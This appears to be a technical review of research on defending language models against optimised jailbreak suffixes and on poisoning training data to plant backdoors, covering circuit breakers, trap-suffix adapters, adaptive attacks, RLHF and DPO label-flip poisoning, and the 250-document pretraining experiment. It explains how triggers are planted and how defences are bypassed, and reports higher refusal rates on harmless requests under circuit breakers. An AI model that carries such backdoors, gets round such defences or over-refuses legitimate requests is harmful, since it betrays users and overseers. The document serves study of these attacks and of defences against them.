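Circuit breakers target the activations that occur while a model produces harmful text, whereas refusal training and adversarial training teach the model how to respond to certain inputs. The idea is that many attacks lead to the same kind of output, so a defence that disrupts how the model produces that output would not need to anticipate each attack.

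Zou and colleagues start with a frozen copy of the model and train a second copy through a small set of added weights. They use two collections of text. One contains harmful responses, mostly without the requests that would normally make the model refuse. The other contains ordinary conversations and refusals that the model should keep. If h is an activation in the frozen copy and h′ is the corresponding activation in the copy under training, the two losses are

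rerouting loss = max(0, h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖, on ordinary text

The rerouting loss measures how closely the two activations, h and h′, point in the same direction. If both are (3,4), the loss is 1. If h stays at (3,4) and h′ is (5,0), the loss is 0.6, and if h′ is (4,−3), at a right angle to h, the loss is zero. The loss is also zero when they point in opposite directions, so it doesn't push the activations past a right angle. Once the activation no longer resembles its old value, the later layers can't use it to continue the harmful response, and the output tends to become incoherent or turn into a refusal. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting and gradually moves half of it to the retain loss, which keeps activations on ordinary text where they were.

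The comparison on Mistral-7B shows how this differs from training against one attack.

| Measure | Mistral-7B-Instruct | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Another language model rewrites the request | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the response | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average over nine attacks and plain requests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
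| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

R2D2 does slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it was trained against, but much worse against most other attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers reduced GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5%. They also reduced the success rate of an attack that directly manipulates activations linked to refusal, much like removing the refusal direction, from 91.2% to 8.7%.

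Llama's MT-Bench score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00, but the model refused more harmless requests. On harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. Llama's four extra refusals per hundred legitimate requests would be noticeable in a chatbot, even if the quality of its other answers stayed the same.

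### Adapters that mislead the search

In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) train the model to misdirect the attacker's search for a suffix. They choose 100 strings that are rare in ordinary text, called trap suffixes, and train an adapter (a small set of added weights) that draws the search towards them. Even if an attack succeeds, its suffix may contain one of these strings, which reveals how the attacker made it.

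The training objective has one term that preserves ordinary performance and four that set the traps. Some of them make a trap suffix appear to be a good solution compared with its neighbours. Another changes the gradient, using the penalty

max(0, slope for the trap token − lowest slope for any other token + margin)

If the trap token's slope is −0.5, the best alternative's is −0.8, and the margin is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4. The penalty disappears once the trap token's slope falls to −0.9, which puts the token at the top of GCG's shortlist. The last term makes the model give a harmless reply, without refusing, when a trap suffix is present. An attack that stops at the first reply that isn't a refusal will then stop too early. In effect, the defender plants triggers with a harmless payload, so a backdoor scanner might flag the model.

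Du and colleagues tested five attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, with 100 requests for each combination, and compared their adapters with twelve other defence set-ups. They report that the adapters cut the average attack success rate from 53% to 1%. The rate was 36% with the perplexity filter and between 0% and 1% with the best guard models, which are separate language models that check a prompt or response. The adapters take up 10 to 50 megabytes, while the guard models need over 13,000.

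However, the 1% includes only jailbreaks whose suffix contained no trap string. Of the 1,500 attempts, 124 (about 8%) succeeded, and tracing identified 109 of those. The figures for the other defences count every jailbreak, so 8% is the fairer number for comparing how often the model gives a harmful answer. That is still a large improvement on 53%, but clearly worse than the best guard models. Tracing identified all 91 jailbreaks from one attack designed for transfer, but only four of nine from GCG.

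A service could also stop the traced attacks by blocking every prompt that contains a trap string. This would cause false alarms, since Du and colleagues' measurements imply that, on Vicuna, about a tenth or more of harmless texts contain one. The rate appears to be lower on the other two models.

The main test may also overstate how well the defence works, because the adapters were trained using harmful questions from *JailbreakBench*, which also supplied the test requests. The effect on ordinary ability was small for Qwen and Llama, whose scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 1.5 and 0.7 points. Vicuna's score fell from 54.6% to 50.4%, which is more than the marginal change Du and colleagues describe.

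### Testing against an attacker who adapts

An attacker who knows about a defence can adapt the attack to get around it. Adaptive evaluation therefore tests a defence with attacks designed against it. Without such tests, a low success rate may only mean that the old attack was badly suited to the defended model.

Zou and colleagues ran GCG directly on a Llama model defended with circuit breakers, with access to its weights, and it succeeded 2.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues report 25% against the same defence using a changed objective, which also transferred well to commercial models. A likely reason for the low GCG figure is that a model with circuit breakers can produce the affirmative opening that GCG targets and then break down before it gives a harmful answer.

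In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) found a larger gap for an attack that optimises the input embeddings directly. Zou and colleagues had measured success rates of 9.6% on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral, and Schwinn reached 100% with a few simple changes. The attack needs white-box access and cannot be typed into a chat window. Schwinn acknowledges that the result may not carry over to more realistic attacks, but it still contradicts the claim that circuit breakers reliably withstand embedding attacks, which Zou and colleagues had included as a worst case. A defence that fails in the worst case can still be useful, and a 25% success rate is well below what GCG achieves on many undefended models.

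Snare is also hard to evaluate because it distorts the gradient on purpose, so a failed gradient search is weak evidence that no working suffix exists. In research on image classifiers, stalling an attack by making its gradients uninformative is called gradient obfuscation, and attackers have often defeated such defences by changing the optimisation. Du and colleagues have some better evidence. Suffixes they optimised on the original models, where the gradients were normal, did not work on the defended versions.

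They also ran adaptive tests in which the attacker knew some or all of the trap strings and avoided them, or searched for up to 4,000 steps. GCG never succeeded, but the test of known traps used only 25 requests on Qwen. Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%, and GCG had succeeded on only 28% of requests to the undefended Qwen. The attacker also kept GCG's usual objective, which Huang and colleagues changed to get past circuit breakers.

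In March 2026, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues reported in *Claudini* that AI research agents had developed stronger white-box attacks than more than 30 earlier methods. They argued that defences should be tested against at least this kind of automated search. This also matters for older results on filters, because Jain and colleagues attributed the perplexity filter's strength partly to the weakness of the search methods then available, and warned that this could change quickly.

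### Where detection is enough

Some researchers think optimised suffixes have had little practical impact, despite the amount of work on them, because filters easily detect their unreadable text. Attempts to make the text more natural often weaken the attack or change the meaning of the request. The 2023 tests and the more recent ones support this view. In Du and colleagues' comparison, a perplexity filter reduced GCG's success rate from 28% to 4% on Qwen and from 71% to 9% on Vicuna.

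The argument applies to services whose operator runs the model, sees every prompt and can put a filter in front of it. The attacker then has only black-box access and usually does not know the filter's threshold or which model computes the perplexity. Jain and colleagues consider this the most realistic setting and compare it to other commercial systems that depend partly on keeping their models secret. But a service is protected only if it runs a filter and accepts false alarms. Filtering is probably harder for agents that read source code, tables or web pages, where legitimate text can look as improbable as an optimised suffix.

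A filter does not protect an open-weight model that an attacker has downloaded, because the attacker can run the model without it. Defences in the weights remain in place, but an attacker who can run GCG on a model can often fine-tune it as well, and Jain and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals without any suffix. The suffix is then mainly useful for attacking other models by transfer.

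Perplexity filters also fail when an attack produces readable text. Du and colleagues tested one against an attack that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the attack's success rate on the three models stayed at 61% for Qwen, 29% for Llama and 49% for Vicuna. In the best set-ups, guard models stopped nearly all of these attacks, because they classify a prompt or response by its meaning rather than by how improbable its wording is.

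## A trigger word planted through human feedback

A planted trigger can be an ordinary word, which a perplexity filter would let through. But the payloads of early backdoors were narrow. The image classifier in *BadNets* (2017) classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a small sticker on it. Text classifiers had the same vulnerability. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes a meaningless pair of letters that makes a sentiment classifier label a text negative. Lyu also found that the trigger draws the classifier's attention away from the other words, much as successful suffixes do in chat models.

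In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in instruction-following models by adding between 20 and 400 poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data. They trained the models to judge a text positive if it contained the name "James Bond". On thirteen tasks outside the training data, models with 3 and 11 billion parameters mislabelled nearly all the negative texts that mentioned Bond, while their accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. In another version, the trigger made the model produce broken output, such as a single letter.

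In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to create a universal backdoor, a single word that unlocks a harmful answer to any request. This is harder to teach a model than producing a fixed label, because every request needs a different answer and the trigger has to work on subjects that never appeared in the poisoned data. An attacker could use the trigger like a universal suffix, without having to search for one. Their usual trigger was "sudo", the Unix command that lets a user act as administrator. They planted it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the two-step preference training that InstructGPT made well known.

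### How preferences become a reward

Rando and Tramèr used a dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a request meant to provoke harmful behaviour, a model generated two responses, and the annotator marked the less harmful one.

The reward model takes a request p and a response x and returns a number, r(p, x). Training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

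The function σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator would choose the first response. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

In the reinforcement learning step, the chat model answers requests, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. The main part of the quantity it maximises is

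average of r(p, x) − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities differ from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. Without this penalty, the model could end up repeating a few high-scoring responses.

### Reversing the reward model

The attacker in this experiment is one of the annotators, who writes harmful requests that end with the trigger and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The attack on the reward model succeeds if

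r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful)

r(p + trigger, safe) < r(p + trigger, harmful)

The first inequality keeps the backdoor hidden, and the second is the backdoor itself.

Suppose a reward model gives a safe response 2.0 and a harmful one 1.0, with or without the trigger. These scores imply a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the safe response. A poisoned pair is labeled with the harmful response as the preferred one, so its loss is −log 0.27, or 1.3. Training can reduce this loss by changing only the scores given when the trigger is present, for example to 0.5 for the safe response and 2.0 for the harmful one. The safe response's chance then falls to 18%, and the loss on the poisoned pair falls to 0.2. The scores without the trigger stay the same, so the loss on honest pairs does not rise.

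Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker by taking a random share of about 42,500 existing comparisons, adding the trigger to them and swapping their labels. They trained reward models based on Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of about 2,200 test pairs in which the safe response got the higher score.

| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
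|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

With 212 mislabelled pairs, accuracy averaged about 75% without the trigger and 44% with it. Annotators often disagree about such pairs, and Rando and Tramèr say that 75% matches the best results on this dataset. Accuracy without the trigger also limits how far the trigger can lower it, since a reward model with 74% accuracy would score 26% if it reversed every judgement. The reversal is therefore almost complete at 10% poisoning and about two thirds complete at 0.5%.

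Six other triggers, including a single symbol and a string of random characters, gave similar results on the 7B model. Two strategies for choosing which pairs to poison were less effective than random selection. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, accuracy with the trigger was 49.1% when the experimenters poisoned the pairs with the largest gap between the safe and harmful responses, and 54.4% when they poisoned pairs about a single topic.

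### From the reward model to the chat model

Users talk to the chat model, so the attack also has to survive reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr ran the full process with 7B reward models and tested the resulting chat models on 224 requests, with and without the trigger. They scored the responses with an unpoisoned reward model, after removing the trigger from each request so that only the response could affect the result.

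The backdoor appeared in both sizes of chat model when 5% of the pairs, about 2,100, were mislabelled. This is ten times the amount that had pushed the reward model's accuracy below 50%. The backdoor was stronger at 10%. At 3%, the attack worked if the model went through the reinforcement learning data twice. It also worked at 3% if all the poisoned pairs were about murder, but this backdoor had only a limited effect on other harmful topics.

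Responses without the trigger kept their average reward, which Rando and Tramèr take as a sign that the backdoor stays hidden. But this reward measures only harmlessness, and an empty answer is harmless. Some of their sample outputs from models with 10% poisoning are only an ellipsis, which a developer would probably notice.

They also trained 7B models on the poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone. With 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, the trigger did not work on new requests and topics. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes the backdoor universal, though it also makes the backdoor harder to plant.

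### Why so much of the poison has no effect

In supervised fine-tuning, an attacker can write the exact response the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes the responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker controls neither step directly. Training can reinforce a harmful answer only if the chat model happens to produce one. With 0.5% poisoning, the 7B reward model still scores the safe response higher in 42.5% of pairs with the trigger, so its scores often train the chat model away from the attacker's goal.

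The size of the reversal matters too. In theory, the model that best satisfies the objective above multiplies the starting odds between two responses by e^(difference in reward / β). Suppose β is 1 and the starting model gives a harmful answer to 2% of requests with the trigger. If the harmful answer's reward is 1.5 points higher than the safe answer's, its probability rises to only 8%, but a 5-point difference raises it to 75%. Accuracy is the same in both cases because it depends only on which answer gets the higher reward. Rando and Tramèr found that the reversals became larger as they poisoned more pairs.

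This could explain why 5% poisoning succeeded when smaller shares did not, although the 7B reward model's accuracy with the trigger barely changed between 4% and 5%. More poisoned pairs also put more requests with the trigger into reinforcement learning, which may also have helped by giving the chat model more chances to produce a harmful answer and receive a high reward. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects. Rando and Tramèr describe RLHF as a brittle process that depends on many settings, so the exact threshold is also uncertain.

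### Testing the two-stage explanation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model and has no second stage in which the chat model writes new responses. If that stage were the main protection, DPO should be much easier to poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, using the same dataset and the same combination of a trigger and swapped labels. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. The ratings below are for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data.

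| Share of pairs poisoned | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen for their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.3 |

With random pairs, the attack had almost no effect below 4%, so removing the second stage did not lower the threshold much. The comparison with RLHF is rough because the training methods and measures differ, but it suggests that the two stages do not fully explain the threshold.

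Choosing influential pairs lowered the threshold to about 0.5%. But to choose them, the attacker needs the whole dataset and a copy of the model trained on clean data, which an ordinary annotator would not have. The best pairs also depended on the model, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models in the study.

Part of the reason DPO also resists poisoning may be that a model can learn to prefer an answer without learning to produce it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested DPO with 10% poisoned pairs that favoured a negative view of AI. Two models learned to give the poisoned response a higher probability than its alternative in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts. DPO teaches a relative preference, so a model may come to give one response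 a probability of 0.2% and the other 0.1%, and still almost always write something else.

A better-supported explanation is that the attacker cannot write the responses. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who can only send prompts and vote on the answers. This user can word a prompt so that the model sometimes produces the desired false statement, and then upvote it. The main experiments used a method that learns from single upvotes and downvotes, with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000.

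When the experimenters wrote the responses, the model chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. When the model wrote the responses, it chose false claims about invented animals in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before the attack. Its open-ended answers went back to what it had said before training, and even with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, only 16% contained the false claim. With DPO and the smaller dataset, the false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. These effects are much weaker, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

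The same attack was more effective on code, where the model wrote an insecure pattern in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to replace what it knows. A jailbreak may be more like the code attack, since a safety-trained model can already produce harmful text, but the researchers did not test this.

### How much the model and the trigger matter

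The 5% threshold comes from one family of models and one kind of payload. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on 22 models and poisoned 3% of the preference pairs so that a trigger would make the model mention a company, a politician or a political topic. On average, the trigger raised the frequency of these mentions by 0.7 percentage points on Yi-1.5-9B and by 81.9 points on Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

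The increase varied widely with the choice of trigger, from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers on Llama-3-8B. Rando and Tramèr found that seven triggers had similar effects on the reward model. Both findings could hold, since the choice of trigger may matter less for how a model scores text than for what it writes. Fu and colleagues also used another language model to write the poisoned responses, so their attacker had more control than an annotator who only ranks responses.

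They report that the logarithm of the mention frequency rises in a straight line with the poisoned share. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, the equation is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the frequency and r is the poisoned share. With natural logarithms, this gives about 0.3% at a share of 1%, 4% at 3%, and 79% at 5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a little poison can change a model substantially, but on this equation nearly all the change comes after 3%. An apparent threshold may therefore be the steep part of a smooth curve. The equations are only rough guides, however. The one for Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14B gives about 6% at a share of 3%, where the main experiment measured an increase of 65 points.

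A backdoor can also respond to triggers that the attacker never planted. Fu and colleagues put a year in every prompt and poisoned only the pairs labelled 2024 and 2025. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness with earlier years and 27 with the poisoned ones. With 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data, it scored 28 and 32. *GREAT* (2025) reports that backdoors planted through RLHF can likewise respond to unseen triggers. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports backdoors planted during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where there is no reward model to poison.

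### The attacker's position in a real pipeline

Rando and Tramèr assume that the annotator who writes a request also ranks the responses, as in the process that produced their dataset. They point out that a developer could give the two jobs to different people. If 5% of the annotators were attackers and the developer assigned the jobs at random, attackers would do both jobs for 0.25% of the examples. To do both for 5% of the examples, they would have to make up about 22% of the annotators. Honest annotators would also rank the responses to most of the requests that contain the trigger, and their labels would train the reward model to ignore it.

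The experiment also reuses the reward model's training requests for reinforcement learning. With different requests, the chat model would never see the trigger during this stage, and the reversed scores could not influence it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on reactions to Meta's chatbot, using three reward models, each with its own set of prompts for this stage. If such sets leave out the requests that users reacted to, a planted trigger would not reach the chat model. One of the reward models also penalises harmful responses, which would work against the attack.

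A third assumption, that nobody checks the labels, looks more realistic. The developers of Meta's system did not apply major filtering to the user reactions and kept adversarial examples. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive the reaction the developers use, so a small group that reacted to every message would have far more influence than its size suggests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) documents a user who gave positive feedback to jailbroken answers, so labels that reward harmful behaviour occur even without a planned attack. Some developers use such feedback more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat system in production, reports that reward models trained on user signals favoured flattery and other shortcuts, so the team uses them only as additional scores for ranking candidate responses.

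Looking for harmful text would not be an effective check, because this kind of dataset is supposed to contain it. *SAFER* (2025) instead uses a reward model's internal features to find pairs with a large influence on safety. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit the damage without identifying the false labels. In their simplified model, v is the difference between the features of the two responses, and σ(z) is the probability the model gives to the labelled preference. The gradient for a pair is β(σ(z) − 1)v with the correct label and βσ(z)v with the label swapped, so the swap changes it by

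βσ(z)v − β(σ(z) − 1)v = βv

The length of βv does not depend on which response is labeled better or on how far training has progressed. A developer can therefore calculate in advance which pairs would do the most damage if someone had swapped their labels, and remove those pairs or give them less weight. This also removes or down-weights honest pairs with very different responses, which may be the most informative. The analysis covers only swapped labels, not triggers added to requests.

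How many examples an attacker must poison in a larger dataset depends on whether their share or their number matters more. Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that the share does, because two passes at 3% showed the chat model more poisoned requests than one pass at 5% but produced a weaker backdoor. Hillel and colleagues found the opposite for false financial news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without poisoning. In a dataset ten times as large as Rando and Tramèr's, an attacker would need about 21,000 false labels to keep a 5% share, but if the number matters more, the original 2,100 would still be enough, at only 0.5% of the data.

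## How many poisoned documents are needed: the 250-document experiment

Whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents matters most in pretraining, where the data can run to hundreds of billions of tokens. Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data generally assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of it. Souly and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 that used 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker has to write more. For a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

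The 2024 experiments could not test this assumption because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the text always rose together. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn something, which was a reason to doubt that scale protects against poisoning. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published an experiment that kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while their share fell.

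### Training 72 models

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after the 2022 study that found it makes the best use of a given amount of computation. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, which gives twelve combinations of model size and poison count. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which adds another twelve. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

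Each poisoned document started as ordinary text, continued with the trigger, and ended in gibberish. The backdoor works if the model writes normally until it reaches the trigger and then produces gibberish. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless wherever the trigger appears.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the payload partly because it can be observed at every stage of pretraining, whereas a backdoor that removes refusals has no visible effect until after post-training. They had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is visibly degraded by that point.

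### 100 documents failed and 250 worked

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Both models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion for the 600-million-parameter model.

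| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Point in training at which perplexity starts to rise | Approximate rise late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

The smallest model's perplexity rose last and least, even though its share of poison was about 22 times that of the largest model. If the share decided the outcome, the smallest model should have been the most affected. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves for all four sizes nearly coincide.

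The count at which the backdoor appears also explains why 100 documents failed. In the two largest models, the trigger had no effect until they had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the effect then grew steeply. The runs with 100 documents ended just before this point. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents worked, but the minimum could be lower because they tested no number between 100 and 250. In the smallest model, the rise came after about 150 to 250 documents. The "near-constant" number therefore varies by up to about a factor of two across models, which is small compared with the 22-fold difference in training data.

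The 600-million-parameter model needed about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the amount of clean data matters little, although it covers only a fourfold range, with only three runs per combination. Because model size stayed the same, it is also evidence against the explanation that larger models learn faster by just enough to make up for their extra clean text.

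### Why clean data dilute the poison so little

Souly and colleagues tested a subtler payload on Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed pretraining from the halfway point and planted a trigger that makes the model switch from English to German. At each training step, a model processes a batch of examples and updates its weights once. The researchers poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a batch and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

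At a given density of poisoned examples within batches, the attack success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of how many clean batches came in between. When the poisoned examples were packed more tightly into batches, the attack needed more of them to succeed.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 1,024 poisoned examples produce ten updates towards the backdoor if they make up 10% of each batch, but only two if they make up 50%. Within a batch, the model computes all the gradients from the same weights and averages them, so a second poisoned example largely repeats the contribution of the first. An example in a later batch acts on weights that have already moved, and can move them further. This is only a hypothesis,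 but it fits the main experiment. The 250 documents scattered over billions of tokens would rarely share a batch, so there would be almost as many poisoned updates as documents.

The share of poisoned documents could still matter if training on clean data weakens the backdoor quickly. Suppose each poisoned document adds one unit of strength to the backdoor, and clean training gradually erodes it. If a unit added at the start loses about 10% by the end, 250 evenly spaced documents leave about 238 units, and doubling the clean data reduces this only to 227, so the backdoor's strength depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents. If forgetting is a hundred times faster, they leave 25 units, and doubling the clean data halves that, so the strength depends on their share.

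Souly and colleagues trained Pythia until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean data, and the trigger's success rate declined gradually. In another test, with five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the last. How the experimenters arranged the poisoned data also affected the decline, but with no clear pattern. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

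In the five-batch test, clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Near-trigger accuracy, which the poisoning had lowered, recovered quickly, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor temporarily harder to discover by accident.

Training on clean data first did not protect the models from the poison. The experimenters poisoned three Pythia checkpoints, the latest trained on four times as much text as the earliest. At the same learning rate (the size of each update), all three learned the backdoor within four fully poisoned batches.

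### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues tested a harmful payload by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, to make it comply when a request contained the trigger. The training data combined ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused almost all harmful requests without the trigger.

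The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, though this model needed more poisoned examples. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method. They also planted the switch to German in this model, and the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

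For this last experiment, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Setting the ASR to 80% and taking logarithms gives

0.9^β = 0.223 / ln(n/2)

so β is about 32 for 1,000 examples and 37 for 100,000. Both are below the measured range, probably because 0.9 is a rounded value. With 0.94, the results would be 54 and 63. The ratio between them does not depend on this value, and it means that a hundred times as much data raises the required number by only about 17%. If the attack needed a fixed share, the number would rise a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so the weak dependence on n is more reliable than the exact equation.

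The required number is constant only while the rest of the training stays the same. The backdoor that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German needed between 20 and 90 poisoned examples, depending on the learning rate. The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero, whereas clean examples mixed in with the poisoned ones had little effect.

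The experiment also did not test what happens when a developer adds many more refusals. The number of harmful requests paired with refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so only the ordinary instructions increased a hundredfold.

### Later tests of count against share

Fine-tuning experiments by other groups have mostly confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found that a trigger can weaken refusals even if the poisoned examples contain only a harmless expression of agreement. The effect appeared after a few dozen poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to agree when the trigger was present, but then stopped without giving a harmful answer.

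The most direct replication uses a more complicated payload. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to carry out the user's request and, when the trigger was present, quietly take an extra, harmful action. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but it showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by the poisoned share of the data.

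This supports the importance of the count but also shows that the number needed can be much higher. The experiment differs from the earlier ones in its model, training method, threshold for success and payload, so it does not establish whether complicated behaviours need more poison. Chance also has a large effect near the threshold. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed reached success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical.

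Pallakonda and colleagues also found that clean examples keep the backdoor hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when the poisoned examples were in the majority.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data strengthens a backdoor. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, each in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contain no German, but a model can pick up traits from another model's output even when that output seems unrelated to them. Trained on these lists alone, the copy never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 lists to the training data, written for other users without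 the instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show which feature causes the trait, because each one contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). Suppose a simple linear model represents the task with a strength of 3 and the trigger with a strength of 1, and gives them the weights a and b. To predict the trait on poisoned examples, it needs 3a + b = 1. Training usually favours small weights, and the smallest that satisfy this equation are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The model then predicts a trait strength of just 0.1 for a new question that contains only the trigger. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so adding them also requires 3a = 0. This makes b = 1, so the trigger alone produces the full effect.

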